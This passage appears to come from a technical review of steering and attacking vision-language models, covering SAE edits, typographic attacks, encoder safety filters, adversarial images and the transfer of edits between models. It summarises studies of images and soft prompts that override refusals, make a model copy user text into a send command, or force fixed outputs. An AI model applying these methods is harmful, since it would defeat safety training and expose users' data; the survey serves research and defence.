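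Declining to answer should also be controlled in the language model, because whether to decline depends on the question. In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) looked for SAE features in LLaVA-1.6's language model that were more active when it correctly chose "Unanswerable", and for others that were more active when it correctly answered. Their edit strengthens three features of the first kind and weakens three of the second. To protect ordinary answers, they make the edit stronger when the features for declining are already active.

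On UNK-VQA, a set of answerable and unanswerable questions about images, the edit with SAE features raised the share of unanswerable questions the model declined from 33.2% to 50.3%, but lowered accuracy on answerable ones from 37.5% to 31.5%. Telling the model to decline when the evidence is insufficient made it decline far too often. It declined 93.8% of unanswerable questions but answered only 6.1% of answerable ones correctly. The SAE added little to the edit, since the harmonic mean of accuracy on the two kinds of question was 38.7 with SAE features and 38.2 with the same kind of edit made directly from activations, compared with 35.2 for no edit.

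A second benchmark, MM-UPD, pairs each solvable question with an unsolvable version and gives credit only if the model handles both correctly. The last column of the table shows the best of six methods that do not change the activations and reject an answer when a measure of the model's confidence is too low.

| Why the question is unsolvable | No edit | Dr. No | Best confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
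| The correct option is missing | 24.6% | 30.2% | 41.3% |
| The options don't fit the question | 37.2% | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| The question doesn't fit the image | 53.4% | 57.6% | 54.9% |

The first row is the red-car case. An edit in the language model can use the list of options, but Dr. No evidently uses it poorly, and the threshold does better in two of the three rows. If the only goal is fewer unsupported answers, it makes sense to try a threshold before editing anything.

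### Ignoring words written on objects

A typographic attack puts misleading text in a picture, such as a sticky note naming a different object. CLIP is vulnerable because it learned from captions and can read. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) traced the effect to a few attention heads, the separate units that perform attention within a layer. They added text at a known place in 10,000 photographs and measured the share of each head's attention from the CLS token that went to the patches with text. Starting with the heads where this share was highest, they switched off each head's contribution to the CLS token if doing so improved accuracy on pictures with misleading text. They stopped before accuracy on normal pictures fell by a full percentage point.

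In the large version of CLIP, this edit removed 29 of 288 heads. Accuracy on pictures with added text rose from 51.9% to 72.2%, while accuracy on the same kind of pictures without added text barely changed, from 79.8% to 79.5%. As expected, the edit also made the model much worse at reading, and its accuracy at recognising printed words from a short list fell from about 66% to 35.5%.

All of these results are for CLIP as a classifier. Hufe and colleagues warn that models such as LLaVA also use patch vectors, through which the text could still reach the language model. The problem is more serious for LLaVA-1.5, which discards the CLS token. The edit could affect its answers only indirectly, through patches that attend to the altered CLS token, so it may do almost nothing. An edit for LLaVA would have to remove the text from the patch vectors. Joseph and colleagues also measured the benefit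 of disabling written-text features on CLIP alone, so the same caveat applies to their result.

One simpler option is to find text with a separate detector and blur it before the image reaches CLIP. When Hufe and colleagues tried this, it scored 75.1% on the same pictures and beat their own edit at all five model sizes. Blurring should also work with a language model attached, because it removes the text from every patch. However, it adds a detection step for each image and removes text that a user may want the model to read. In complete vision-language models, a prompt may be enough, as it was when Gavrikov and colleagues asked for the object instead of the word written over it.

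Test-time registers also edit the encoder, but they are meant to clean up its patch vectors without retraining, not to choose a particular answer. In some encoders, a few background patches have unusually large activations that describe the whole image instead of the patch. The edit adds an extra, untrained vector while the encoder runs and moves those activations into it.

### Does filtering the encoder keep harmful content out?

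All information about an image reaches the language model through the encoder, so removing a harmful concept there might keep it from the language model. Poppi, Poppi and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Safe-CLIP* by fine-tuning CLIP on 165,000 sets, each containing an ordinary photograph, its caption, and generated versions of both with sexual, violent or otherwise unsafe content. Training moves the vector for each unsafe image towards the original vector for its safe counterpart and keeps the vectors for safe images where they were. Because this changes the encoder's weights, it is more permanent than adding a vector.

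They then put the new encoder into LLaVA without retraining the rest and asked for descriptions of real unsafe images. On a collection of nude images, the share of unsafe descriptions fell from 62.6% to 26.7%. Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues (*SafeR-CLIP*, 2025) repeated the test with a different judge and added their own version, which moves each unsafe image towards the most similar safe example instead of a fixed partner. The first three columns below give the share of unsafe descriptions from LLaVA, and the last gives CLIP's average accuracy on 11 ordinary classification tests.

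| Encoder | Nude images | Explicit images from the web | Images of harm or discrimination | CLIP's ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 75.5% | 56.4% | 24.2% | 74.3% |
| Fine-tuned on safe data only | 66.8% | 52.4% | 17.0% | 67.3% |
| Safe-CLIP | 31.5% | 27.9% | 8.8% | 52.2% |
| SafeR-CLIP | 25.4% | 27.6% | 7.7% | 60.2% |

The filter clearly works to some extent. Fine-tuning on safe data alone achieves at most a fifth of the reduction in unsafe descriptions for nude and explicit images, but nearly half of it for images of harm or discrimination, so the filter adds less for that second group. Even with the better of the two filters, a quarter of the descriptions of nude images are still unsafe, so neither filter keeps all such content out.

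Some of what remains may come from a mismatch between how the encoder is trained and how LLaVA uses it. CLIP's training objective, which both methods adapt, uses one vector for the whole image, while LLaVA receives the patch vectors. Fine-tuning could therefore remove a concept from the whole-image vector but leave it in the patch vectors. A linear probe on the patch vectors before and after fine-tuning would test this. The language model could also infer the concept from the rest of the scene, as it does when it compensates for other weak visual features.

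A vision encoder cannot block the text prompt, which goes straight to the language model, whose knowledge of the subject is unchanged. Both studies tested LLaVA only on describing images, so they don't show how it would respond to a harmful written request accompanied by a harmless picture. A user can also restore a filtered concept by typing what the picture shows. Harmful instructions written inside the picture do pass through the encoder, but the filters were trained on unsafe scenes and may not cover text.

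Filtering also has a drawback when it works. In one example from Yousaf and colleagues, the unsafe caption is "A deadly looking gun on a table next to a child", and the preferred replacement describes a child sitting at a table with food. A language model that receives the replacement can't warn anyone about the gun. A content moderator, or a system that has to recognise dangerous images to refuse them, needs the encoder to preserve the concept. For those uses it is better to leave the encoder alone and control the response in the language model. Filtering makes more sense in a narrow application that should never describe such content, and even there it needs a check on the output. Training an encoder to resist adversarial images addresses a different problem.

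### Cost and what to try first

Every edit in the table below except Safe-CLIP either leaves the original weights unchanged or only switches parts off. Finding the edit takes most of the effort.

| Edit | Place | Main requirement | Tested through a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| VTI | Both | 50 images with correct and incorrect captions | Yes, each part alone and together |
| Dyslexify | Encoder | Labelled images with and without added text; about 6.5 hours on one H200 GPU for the large CLIP | No |
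| Safe-CLIP | Encoder | 165,000 sets of safe and unsafe examples, and fine-tuning | Yes, for descriptions |
| Textual steering vectors | Language model | A few example sentences, and 500 to 600 labelled questions to choose the layer and strength | Yes |
| SAVE | Language model | An SAE and 10,000 yes-or-no questions | Yes |
| Dr. No | Language model | An SAE and labelled answerable and unanswerable questions | Yes |

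SAVE and Dr. No have modest requirements only if someone has already trained an SAE for the model. Training the SAE that SAVE used for LLaVA-1.6 took about 1.2 million image-caption pairs. VTI and the textual vectors do not require this training. In the experiments by Gan and colleagues, the simple difference of averages beat SAE features overall.

It makes sense to start with methods that require no edit, such as a prompt, a confidence threshold or blurring. If those fail, the next step is a linear probe on the visual tokens. When the probe finds the information but the answers don't reflect it, the language model is the better place to edit first. When the information is present earlier in the encoder but weak in its output, an encoder edit is more promising, because the language model may not be able to recover it. If the aim is to change how the model describes every image, either place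 can work, and VTI's 50 examples are few enough to try both. Comparing the two edits fairly means tuning each until the answers are equally long, then measuring both the intended change and accuracy on unrelated questions.

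## Causing the same change with an altered image

The edits described so far require access to the model's software or weights. Someone who can only supply a picture has to find pixels that make the encoder produce the changed vectors. The encoder is differentiable, so anyone with its weights can calculate how each pixel affects the output and adjust all the pixels together.

The adjustments can be very small because there are so many pixels. Suppose a feature's activation changes by gᵢ for each unit of change in colour value i. Moving every colour value by ε in the helpful direction raises the activation by

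ε · (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|).

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and typically move the encoder's output by about ε · √(g₁² + g₂² + … + gₙ²). LLaVA-1.5 takes in 338,688 colour values, so a coordinated change can have up to √338,688 ≈ 582 times the effect of noise. Real encoders aren't linear, so this is only a rough guide, but it explains how a barely visible change can ruin an answer.

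### What the attacker optimises

Researchers limit the change with a perturbation budget, ε, the most that any colour value may move. Colour values have 256 levels, so a budget of 4/255 allows a shift of four levels, or 1.6% of the range. Let d be the change to the pixels and D a measure of distance between two sets of encoder vectors. An attacker who only wants a wrong answer pushes the features away from those of the clean image:

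maximise D(E(x + d), E(x)), with every |dᵢ| ≤ ε.

An attacker who wants the model to report a particular scene takes a picture of that scene, x*, and pulls the features towards it:

minimise D(E(x + d), E(x*)), with the same limit.

Neither formula contains the question or the language model. The alternative is to optimise through the whole model for a chosen output y, over a set of questions q:

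minimise −Σ log p(y | x + d, q), with the same limit.

The encoder-only calculations take much less computation. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (Zini, Addad and Kapusta, 2026) reports attacks on four open models whose encoders held between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters. On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, altering one image through the encoder took about 100 seconds, while optimising through the whole model had not succeeded after 20 minutes.

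Control over the output has three levels: a wrong answer, a chosen object or scene, and chosen wording or behaviour. Encoder-only objectives reliably produce a wrong answer, and they can often make the model describe a chosen scene if the attacker has the target's own encoder. There is no good evidence that they can control the wording.

### A wrong answer

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2024) introduced VT-Attack in *Break the Visual Perception*. It pushes each patch vector away from its original value and from the average of similar patches, and pushes the CLS token away from the image's caption. They tested it on Otter, an open model built on CLIP, with a budget of 8/255. Otter gave wrong answers to 91% of requests for a caption, 72% of general questions and 83% of requests for detail. A whole-model attack reached 81% on captions but only 14% and 17% on the other two, barely more than random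 noise (11% and 13%).

The wrong answers had little to do with the picture. LLaVA described a dog lying on the ground as a person holding a cellphone, and different models gave unrelated answers to the same altered image. The alteration seems to have removed information, leaving the language model to guess from what remained.

*VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler objective that only lowers the cosine similarity between the patch vectors of the clean and altered images, so it needs no caption, question or label. The table shows averages for LLaVA-1.5 with 7 and 13 billion parameters and OpenFlamingo-9B, all of which use CLIP. CIDEr measures how closely a caption matches captions written by people.

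| Test | Clean images | 2/255 | 4/255 | Drop at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions (CIDEr) | 104.8 | 9.8 | 5.8 | 94.5% |
| Flickr30k captions (CIDEr) | 71.6 | 9.5 | 5.1 | 92.9% |
| TextVQA, questions about writing in pictures (accuracy) | 33.3 | 12.9 | 8.1 | 75.7% |
| VQAv2, general questions (accuracy) | 66.2 | 39.5 | 36.3 | 45.2% |
| POPE, whether an object is present (F1 score) | 78.1 | 51.9 | 49.0 | 37.3% |

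The 75.7% drop that the abstract gives for question answering is the TextVQA figure, and the drop on VQAv2 is much smaller. Mei and colleagues suggest this is because the language model attends less to the image when it answers questions. A simpler explanation is that a model can guess the likely answer to many general questions without seeing the image. VEAttack also isn't the strongest method on every test. On VQAv2, VT-Attack lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy to about 21%, compared with 38% for VEAttack.

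The attack's strength depends heavily on which encoder outputs it targets and how it compares them. Attacking only the CLS token reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's captioning score to 25.5, attacking both the CLS token and the patch vectors reduced it to 10.5, and attacking only the patch vectors reduced it to 7.1. This is expected because LLaVA discards the CLS token. Using Euclidean distance instead of cosine similarity weakened the attack, leaving a score of 39.6.

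Mei and colleagues also prove that if the projector is a single matrix, the change must reach the language model's input. The change after the projector is at least σ times the change before it, where σ is the matrix's smallest singular value. They measured σ as about 0.597 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, but that model's projector isn't a single matrix, so the proof doesn't strictly apply. A change in the input also might not alter the answer, so the measured results are better evidence than the proof.

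The next table compares the compute used by VEAttack and by whole-model attacks on LLaVA-1.5-7B. APGD is a standard whole-model method, and the ensemble is a stronger one.

| Attack | Optimises through | COCO captions: score / hours | TextVQA: accuracy / hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 115.5 / – | 37.1% / – |
| APGD | Whole model | 13.1 / 25.5 | 8.1% / 22.7 |
| Ensemble | Whole model | 3.1 / 41.9 | 0.0% / 37.8 |
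| VT-Attack | Encoder | 12.2 / 65.0 | 10.0% / 64.8 |
| VEAttack, 4/255 | Encoder | 7.1 / 8.5 | 10.1% / 6.7 |
| VEAttack, 8/255, shorter run | Encoder | 5.5 / 5.3 | 9.4% / 4.1 |

The paper claims an eightfold saving over the ensemble, but this is true only of the last row. With the 4/255 budget, the saving is about fivefold, and the ensemble does more damage in both tests. Adding the language model's activations to VEAttack's objective hardly helped. The captioning score went from 7.1 to 7.3 on COCO and from 6.3 to 5.4 on Flickr30k, while the running time nearly quadrupled.

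The encoder-only approach has a clearer advantage when the attacker doesn't know what the model will be asked. Images that APGD optimised for VQAv2 cut VQAv2 accuracy from 74.5% to 25.3%, but only halved the captioning score, to 58.5. Images it optimised for captioning left VQAv2 accuracy at 45.9%. VEAttack used the same images for both tasks and reduced the captioning score to 7.1 and VQAv2 accuracy to 38.4%.

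An attack on CLIP works on many models because they share the same frozen encoder. Attacks did not transfer this way when Mei and colleagues prepared images on the heavily adapted encoders of mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL, with a budget of 16/255. The images reduced those models' captioning scores from well over 100 to 9.1 and 19.3, but LLaVA-1.5 still scored 114.5 and 119.4 on them, about the same as on clean images. VT-Attack failed in the same way.

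Mei and colleagues attribute the failure to adaptation that moved these encoders' features away from CLIP's. That is plausible, but the encoders may instead be too different. Qwen-VL started from a larger CLIP model than LLaVA's, and images prepared on LLaVA's CLIP barely affected either model. Testing one encoder before and after adaptation would distinguish between the two explanations.

### A chosen object or scene

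Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023) made an influential early attempt, AttackVLM, in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*. They chose a target sentence, generated an image of it, and altered an unrelated photograph so that its features moved closer to those of the generated image. They computed the alterations using open surrogate encoders, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, then tested the altered photographs on other models.

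This had almost no effect on LLaVA. The similarity between its answers and the target sentence rose from 0.388 to 0.400, while MiniGPT-4's rose from 0.417 to 0.522. LLaVA's score reached 0.542 only when Zhao and colleagues repeatedly queried the model and adjusted the image based on its answers, which no longer relies on the encoder alone. Making the image's vector more similar to CLIP's vector for the sentence, rather than for a drawing of the sentence, worked less well on all six target models.

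AttackVLM was limited against LLaVA because none of the surrogates it lists was LLaVA's own encoder, and because it matched one vector for the whole image, while LLaVA uses the patch vectors. Later studies removed both limitations by assuming access to the target's encoder and matching its full output. How well altered images work on closed models is harder to determine, since the attacker has to guess which encoder the model uses.

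Zini and colleagues tested both causing wrong descriptions and causing descriptions of a chosen scene under the same conditions, so their results are the easiest to compare. They paired 1,000 ImageNet photographs at random with target photographs, and a language model judged whether each description's meaning had changed or matched the target. Their smallest perturbation budget, 0.05, is about 13/255, and their largest is about 51/255.

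| Model | Wrong description, 0.05 | Chosen description, 0.05 | Chosen description, 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 93.7% | 9.2% | 25.0% |
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 99.8% | 41.2% | 45.9% |
| FastVLM-7B | 99.8% | 26.4% | 29.5% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 93.0% | 2.0% | 1.6% |

Making the model give a wrong description is far easier than making it give a chosen one, because many sets of features lead to a wrong description and few lead to the intended one. Phi-3.5-Vision resisted the targeted attack almost completely but not the untargeted one, and the study doesn't explain why.

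The low rates for chosen scenes seem to be due more to the method than to the models. In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) used a method called TokRA to pull every visual token towards the token at the same position in the target picture. TokRA matches tokens after the projector, so it uses the encoder and the projector but not the language model. They counted a scene as completely replaced only if the model identified the target as the main object, answered that it was present and answered that the original object was absent. They tested Qwen3-VL on 469 pairs of COCO photographs.

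| Budget | Confirms the target is present | Complete replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 35.0% | 8.7% |
| 4/255 | 80.6% | 38.2% |
| 8/255 | 98.3% | 64.4% |

At 16/255, TokRA's rate of complete replacement rose to 72%. A whole-model attack optimised for a description of the target stayed at around 24% from 4/255 upwards. It beat TokRA on the question used for optimisation, but often failed to make the model deny that the original object was present. The comparison is a little unfair to the whole-model attack, which was optimised on only one question. Using many questions might have helped, but would have taken more computation.

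On Qwen2.5-VL, TokRA completely replaced 33.0% of scenes at 4/255, while Zini and colleagues obtained 9.2% on a model from the same family with a perturbation budget three times as large. TokRA used cosine similarity and Zini and colleagues used squared error, which may explain part of the gap, given how much the choice of distance affected VEAttack's results. The studies also used different images and judges.

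The language model can counteract a targeted attack of this kind, whereas an untargeted one leaves it no other information to use. In *Corrupted but Correct*, Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to make Qwen2.5-VL-7B describe 200 COCO photographs as a coconut, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. They optimised through the encoder, then through the whole model, but the word appeared in only 38 descriptions. They then tracked the rank of "coconut" among the 152,064 entries in the model's vocabulary at successive points in the model. At the projector's output, it ranked on average 5,724 places higher than for clean images in the successful cases and 3,619 places higher in a sample of the most resistant ones. By the last layer of the language model, it was still 3,754 places higher in the successful cases, but 1,580 places lower in the resistant ones.

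Arokiaraj and colleagues conclude that the encoder shifts by a comparable amount in both groups and that the language model determines the outcome. The claim about the language model is consistent with the blue banana, where a model can encode the visible colour and still answer "yellow". The claim about the encoder is less convincing, because the shift was more than 50% larger in the successful cases. They also report that "coconut" ranked exactly 3,488th as the next word after "A" for every image, clean or altered. Different photographs should give at least slightly different ranks, so that measurement probably didn't depend on the image.

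The study covers one model and one target, and its evidence is correlational. TokRA's results on the same model family suggest that a language model's resistance weakens when the attack changes the visual tokens more thoroughly. If every token exactly matched those of the target picture, the language model would receive no information from the original image.

### Chosen wording or behaviour

Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Image Hijacks*, showed that an attacker with access to the whole model can do much more. They optimised images through a version of LLaVA with a 13-billion-parameter language model, using a large set of ordinary instructions, then tested them on held-out instructions. The model produced a fixed sentence word for word in 0% of cases with a budget of 2/255, 94% with 4/255 and 99% with 8/255.

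Altered images also made the model copy the user's text into a command that would send it to someone else. This worked in 73 to 96% of cases at budgets from 4/255 to 32/255. Other images overrode the model's safety training in most tests.

Changing what the model treated as true was much harder. Bailey and colleagues tried to make it answer as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome, including on questions such as which river runs beside it. With no limit on how much the pixels could change, it did so on 17 of 20 test questions. When each pixel could change by at most 8/255, it did so on only one. An image can therefore make the model output a fixed sentence under a limit that is far too tight to consistently change what it treats as true.

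Their results include some direct evidence that this doesn't work through features alone. They tried to alter an image so that its vectors were close to those of a written prompt, but couldn't get them close enough to affect the model's behaviour. Image and text vectors occupy separate regions, which is known as the modality gap. The experiment was informal, but it is consistent with AttackVLM's poor results when making an image's features closer to a sentence's.

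Later encoder-only attacks need less computation and are better at replacing scenes, but studies that try to produce a chosen response still rely on the language model. *Attention Hijacking* (2026) aims to produce the same response to different questions and assumes complete knowledge of the target model. *VisInject* (2026) distinguishes disrupting an answer from injecting a phrase, and notes that AnyAttack, which generates pixel changes from CLIP's features of a target picture, has no built-in way to encode a specific output phrase.

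*VISOR* (2025) comes closest to reproducing a steering edit with an image. It searches for one image that, across many prompts, produces activations in the language model similar to those a steering vector would produce. Its successor, *VISOR++* (2025), reports nearly the same control as steering vectors on two models and no loss on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Its images had a weak effect on unseen models. People can use such an image without access to the model's activations, but they need that access to prepare one.

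An encoder-only attacker could influence the wording only indirectly, by using a target picture that contains written instructions. This would work only if the language model obeys text it reads in an image.

### Precision compared with a feature edit

Clamping one SAE unit shifts every patch vector along one known direction. An altered image usually can't reproduce this shift exactly, because LLaVA-1.5's encoder has fewer input values than output values and the attacker can change each input only slightly. The mismatch moves the patch vectors along other directions, which changes other features.

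Neither the push nor the pull objective targets a single feature. Pushing rewards any movement away from the clean vectors. Pulling towards a photograph of a cat also pulls towards its lighting, background and camera angle. At small budgets this produces mixtures of the original and the target, and even successful replacements can keep part of the original. In one of TokRA's successes, Qwen3-VL described the tabby cat from the target image lying on the sunlit stone steps from the original photograph of a dog.

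*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) examined such changes with a 49,152-unit SAE, using 10,000 pairs of clean and attacked images for a CLIP model. When the researchers replaced the attacked activations with the SAE's reconstruction, CLIP still misclassified most images. The SAE may have filtered out some of the attack, but much of the harmful change evidently lies in features it represents.

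*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that pixel perturbations are typically uninterpretable, whereas an SAE edit changes a specific feature. This advantage is smaller in the model's answer than inside the encoder, as shown by the object-removal test by Kravets and colleagues, where the answers included invented details.

A direct comparison would alter an image so that its features move towards E(x) + s · w, rather than towards those of another photograph, then count how many other SAE units moved and compare the answers. It would also need to test many images, because a feature edit applies to any image, while most pixel changes are made for a single one. Universal perturbations are an exception. *Exploiting Vision Encoder Vulnerabilities for Universal Adversarial Perturbations on Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports a single pixel pattern,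 optimised on the encoder alone, that disrupts answers about many images and in several models with the same encoder. But that pattern only makes answers wrong, while a feature edit can push many images towards the same concept.

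## Reusing an edit on a different model

A good edit takes work to find, so it would be useful to reuse it on many models. This is easy when the models contain the same frozen encoder, as in the Gemma 3 models that Ferrando and colleagues edited. If the encoders differ, even if only in the random numbers that started their training, a direction from one will usually do nothing useful in the other until someone works out how their activations correspond. An altered image sometimes works on a model with a different encoder without this step.

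### The same function with different activations

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, explain the difference with two networks that compute exactly the same function. The first turns an input x into H activations, φ(x), and combines them using a list of weights w, so its output is w · φ(x). The second holds the same activations in rotated form, Q⁻¹φ(x), and its weights are Qᵀw, which undo the rotation:

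(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x).

The two networks agree on every input, including altered ones, so any change to an image affects both equally. Now suppose someone adds a vector δ to the activations instead. The first output changes by w · δ and the second by (Qᵀw) · δ = w · (Qδ). For a given length, the most effective δ for the first network points along w. The share of its effect that carries over to the second network, which Gupta and colleagues call the transfer ratio, is then

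R = w · (Qw) / ‖w‖² = cos θ,

where θ is the angle between w and Qw.

For example, suppose the first network has two activations with weights (0.6, 0.8). Adding (3, 4) to the activations raises its output by 5. If the second network's activations are the first's rotated by 90 degrees, its weights are (−0.8, 0.6), and the same edit changes its output by −2.4 + 2.4 = 0. Rotating the edit in the same way gives (−4, 3), which raises the second network's output by 5.

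In many dimensions, almost every rotation weakens the edit about as much as a quarter turn would. If Q is random, Qw is equally likely to point in any direction, so R behaves like one coordinate of a random vector of length 1. The squares of the H coordinates add up to 1, so R² averages 1/H. The average size of R is close to √(2/(πH)), or about 0.025 in 1,024 dimensions (the width of LLaVA-1.5's encoder) and 0.012 in 4,096 (the width of its 7-billion-parameter language model). Making the edit 40 times stronger to compensate for an R of 0.025 would overwhelm everything else in the activations. R is also negative half the time, and then the edit pushes the output the wrong way.

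The chance that an attack transfers strongly falls exponentially with the number of dimensions, but the average size of the harm falls only with the square root of that number. The paper's summary gives the exponential rate for the harm itself. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks can differ by more than a rotation. The networks may not even have the same width. For example, a CLIP direction with 1,024 numbers can't be added to a SigLIP vector with 1,152.

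### Experiments on three kinds of model

The researchers first trained ten image classifiers with the same architecture and data but different random seeds. They looked for a single change that would make a classifier mistake 20 pictures of one class for another class, applying it either to the pixels or to the activations at a chosen layer. The pixel changes worked about as well, or slightly less well, on classifiers that hadn't been used to find them. The activation changes mostly failed on those classifiers, although changes at the first layer sometimes worked a little. Making the activation changes larger or optimising them on up to seven classifiers at once didn't improve transfer.

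For language models, Gupta and colleagues optimised soft prompts of 80 vectors to override refusals. A soft prompt fits only models of the same width, so they sorted the eight models they tested into three groups by width. The prompts almost always failed on other models in the same group. The optimisation was unstable even on the attacked model, which they list as a limitation.

They then made 13 closely related models by fine-tuning one Llama 3 model on three datasets for up to 800 steps and saving copies along the way. Soft prompts transferred well among these, often with the same success rate as on the attacked model.

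The models' activations were compared using cosine similarity and centred kernel alignment (CKA). Cosine similarity measures the angle between the two models' activation vectors for the same input. It was above 0.9 for every pair of fine-tuned variants and below 0.05 for independently developed models. CKA measures how similar each pair of inputs is within each model, then compares the two models' sets of similarities. It was above 0.99 for the fine-tuned variants but ranged from about 0.4 to 0.99 for the independent models.

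Some independent models therefore had nearly perfect CKA and a cosine near zero. A rotation would produce this result, because rotating all of a model's activations leaves the similarities between inputs unchanged. A high CKA suggests that a direction could be translated between two models, and a high cosine suggests that it might work without translation, but neither is proof. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA of 0.864 for untrained language models with random weights and 0.612 for trained ones, so part of a high score can come from the architecture alone. Average cosine can also be high just because all the activations share one large component.

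For vision-language models, the researchers optimised a text suffix to override refusals in two models at a time and tested it, without any image, on 14 others. Success ranged from 0 to 100%. It tended to be higher when the language models came from the same family, but sharing a vision encoder made little difference.

### Why images that override refusals rarely transferred

Gupta and colleagues were trying to explain a puzzling result from *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024), which studied more than 40 open models and optimised images to make them comply with harmful requests. The images always worked on the model they were optimised against, across many different requests, but had almost no effect on other models, even those with the same vision encoder or language model. Optimising an image against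 eight models at once took about as many steps as optimising it against one, and the image worked on all eight but on no others.

They did find some partial exceptions among near-copies:

- **Extra training data.** Four models started from the same encoder, language model and random projector weights, and three of them trained on additional data. An image made for the first raised the others' score for harmful and useful answers from about 15% to between 40 and 60%, compared with 87.5% for the attacked model.
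- **Later copies of one model.** An image made after one pass through the training data worked less and less well as training continued. After three passes the score was about 40%, not far above the 30% without an attack.
- **Groups of near-copies.** Images optimised on eight models very similar to the target transferred almost fully.

Even the eight near-copies didn't help against a model whose developers had trained the projector alone before training it together with the language model. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this amounts to starting the joint training from a different projector, and suggest that the connection between encoder and language model matters for transfer.

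Another explanation they offer is that an image gives the optimiser too much freedom. A text attack of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 160,000 has about 10¹⁰⁴ possibilities, while a 512-by-512 colour image has about 10 to the power of 1.9 million. With so many images that work on the attacked model, the optimiser is unlikely to find one that also works on other models. This would also explain why attacking eight models was no harder than attacking one.

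Schaeffer and colleagues were careful not to claim that transfer was impossible, and later work supports that caution. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports images that each override refusals for many requests and also work on models they weren't made for.

### Is the projector where models diverge?

An altered picture is an input, so the simple theory seems to predict that it should transfer to other models. Gupta and colleagues argue that the language model receives only projected vectors, so an image attack is more like a change to its activations. To locate the problem, they ran 100 small photographs through pairs of models and compared the vectors before the projector, after it, and in the language model's last layer. After the projector, no pair had a high cosine similarity. In the last layer, the vectors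 were very similar again for models built on the same language model.

The researchers next optimised the projected vectors directly instead of the image. These attacks did transfer, and they conclude that the projector prevents the image attacks from transferring.

That conclusion is reasonable, but the experiment also shows that cosine similarity can fail to predict transfer. The projected vectors had low similarity across models, yet edits to them transferred. This is probably because similarity measures how alike the models' representations of pictures are, while an edit's effect depends on how the rest of the network uses the edited vector. Two systems built on the same language model will use an input vector in much the same way, even if their projectors turn the same picture into different vectors. In the theory, edits can't transfer between models whose vectors are this dissimilar,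 because the activations and the weights that use them rotate together.

The results of Schaeffer and colleagues don't isolate the projector's effect either. Most of the transfer disappeared after two more passes of ordinary training without a new projector, and that training also changed the language model.

The projector also doesn't block every image attack. VEAttack disrupted several models that share CLIP but have different projectors, and some attacks that change what a model reports seeing transfer to closed models. Gupta and colleagues list several ways the successful attacks differ from those of Schaeffer and colleagues. Some use visibly meaningful changes, some provoke generally toxic text instead of obedience, and some aim at one output instead of working for every request. Gupta and colleagues don't know which of these differences is decisive.

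Training may force every projector to use the encoder's normal features in a similar way. A projector that turned cat features into something other than a cat would produce wrong captions, so an image that produces cat features should make many models report a cat. Nothing in training makes projectors treat vectors that no ordinary picture produces alike, and an image that overrides refusals may depend on such vectors. If so, an edit that imitates a real visual concept should be easier to reuse than one found by unrestricted optimisation. Gupta and colleagues tested only models with a separate encoder and projector, so their results provide little evidence about designs like Gemma-4-12B.

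### Translating a direction

When two models differ mainly by a rotation, a researcher can estimate it and rotate the edit. The method is to run the same inputs through models A and B and fit a map from one set of activations to the other:

h_B ≈ M · h_A + b.

Adding a direction v to h_A then corresponds to adding M · v to h_B. The offset b cancels out, because a direction is a difference between two activations. (*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025), which carries steering vectors from small language models to larger ones, keeps the offset in its formula. Strictly, it shouldn't be there.)

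A probe needs a different map from an edit, because using it on B means first translating B's activations back to A. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) explains that the right map for a probe is the transpose of the map from B to A. The maps for probes and edits are the same if the translation between models is a pure rotation, but not in general. Someone who finds a direction with a probe and then steers with it can easily use the wrong map.

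In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) found directions for six emotions in Ministral-3-8B and added them at the image positions inside the language model of Qwen3-VL-8B while it processed photographs of faces. Without translation, the two models' directions for the same emotion had a cosine near zero, and the edit had essentially no selective effect. To translate between the models, they then estimated a rotation from 3,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs, without emotion labels. With this rotation, the average cosine rose to 0.47, and the edit raised the log-probability of the intended emotion by 3.33, compared with 4.96 for Qwen3-VL's own directions. A rotation estimated from neutral faces did better, at 4.11, so using images related to the concept helps.

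These edits were in the language model, but Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, translated directions from a text-only model into a vision encoder. For each word, they calculated the direction that most raises the model's tendency to produce that word, averaged over many inputs. They did this at a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B and at the last block of Qwen3-VL-2B's vision encoder, where the calculation runs back from the answer through the language model. They fitted a rotation between the two sets of directions on 1,446 words, then used it to translate the differences between pairs of objects left out of the fit, such as "elephant" minus "dog", from Llama to the encoder.

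Adding the translated direction to the patches of a dog photograph made Qwen3-VL report an elephant. Over 24 pairs of objects and four source models (three of them text-only), the edit changed the reported object 87% of the time, compared with 99% for Qwen3-VL's own directions. Editing only one half of a picture of two dogs made the model report the new object in that half 92% of the time. A rotation fitted to randomly matched words never worked. On a plain grey image, the edit produced the new object only 26% of the time, so its success depends partly on what the picture shows.

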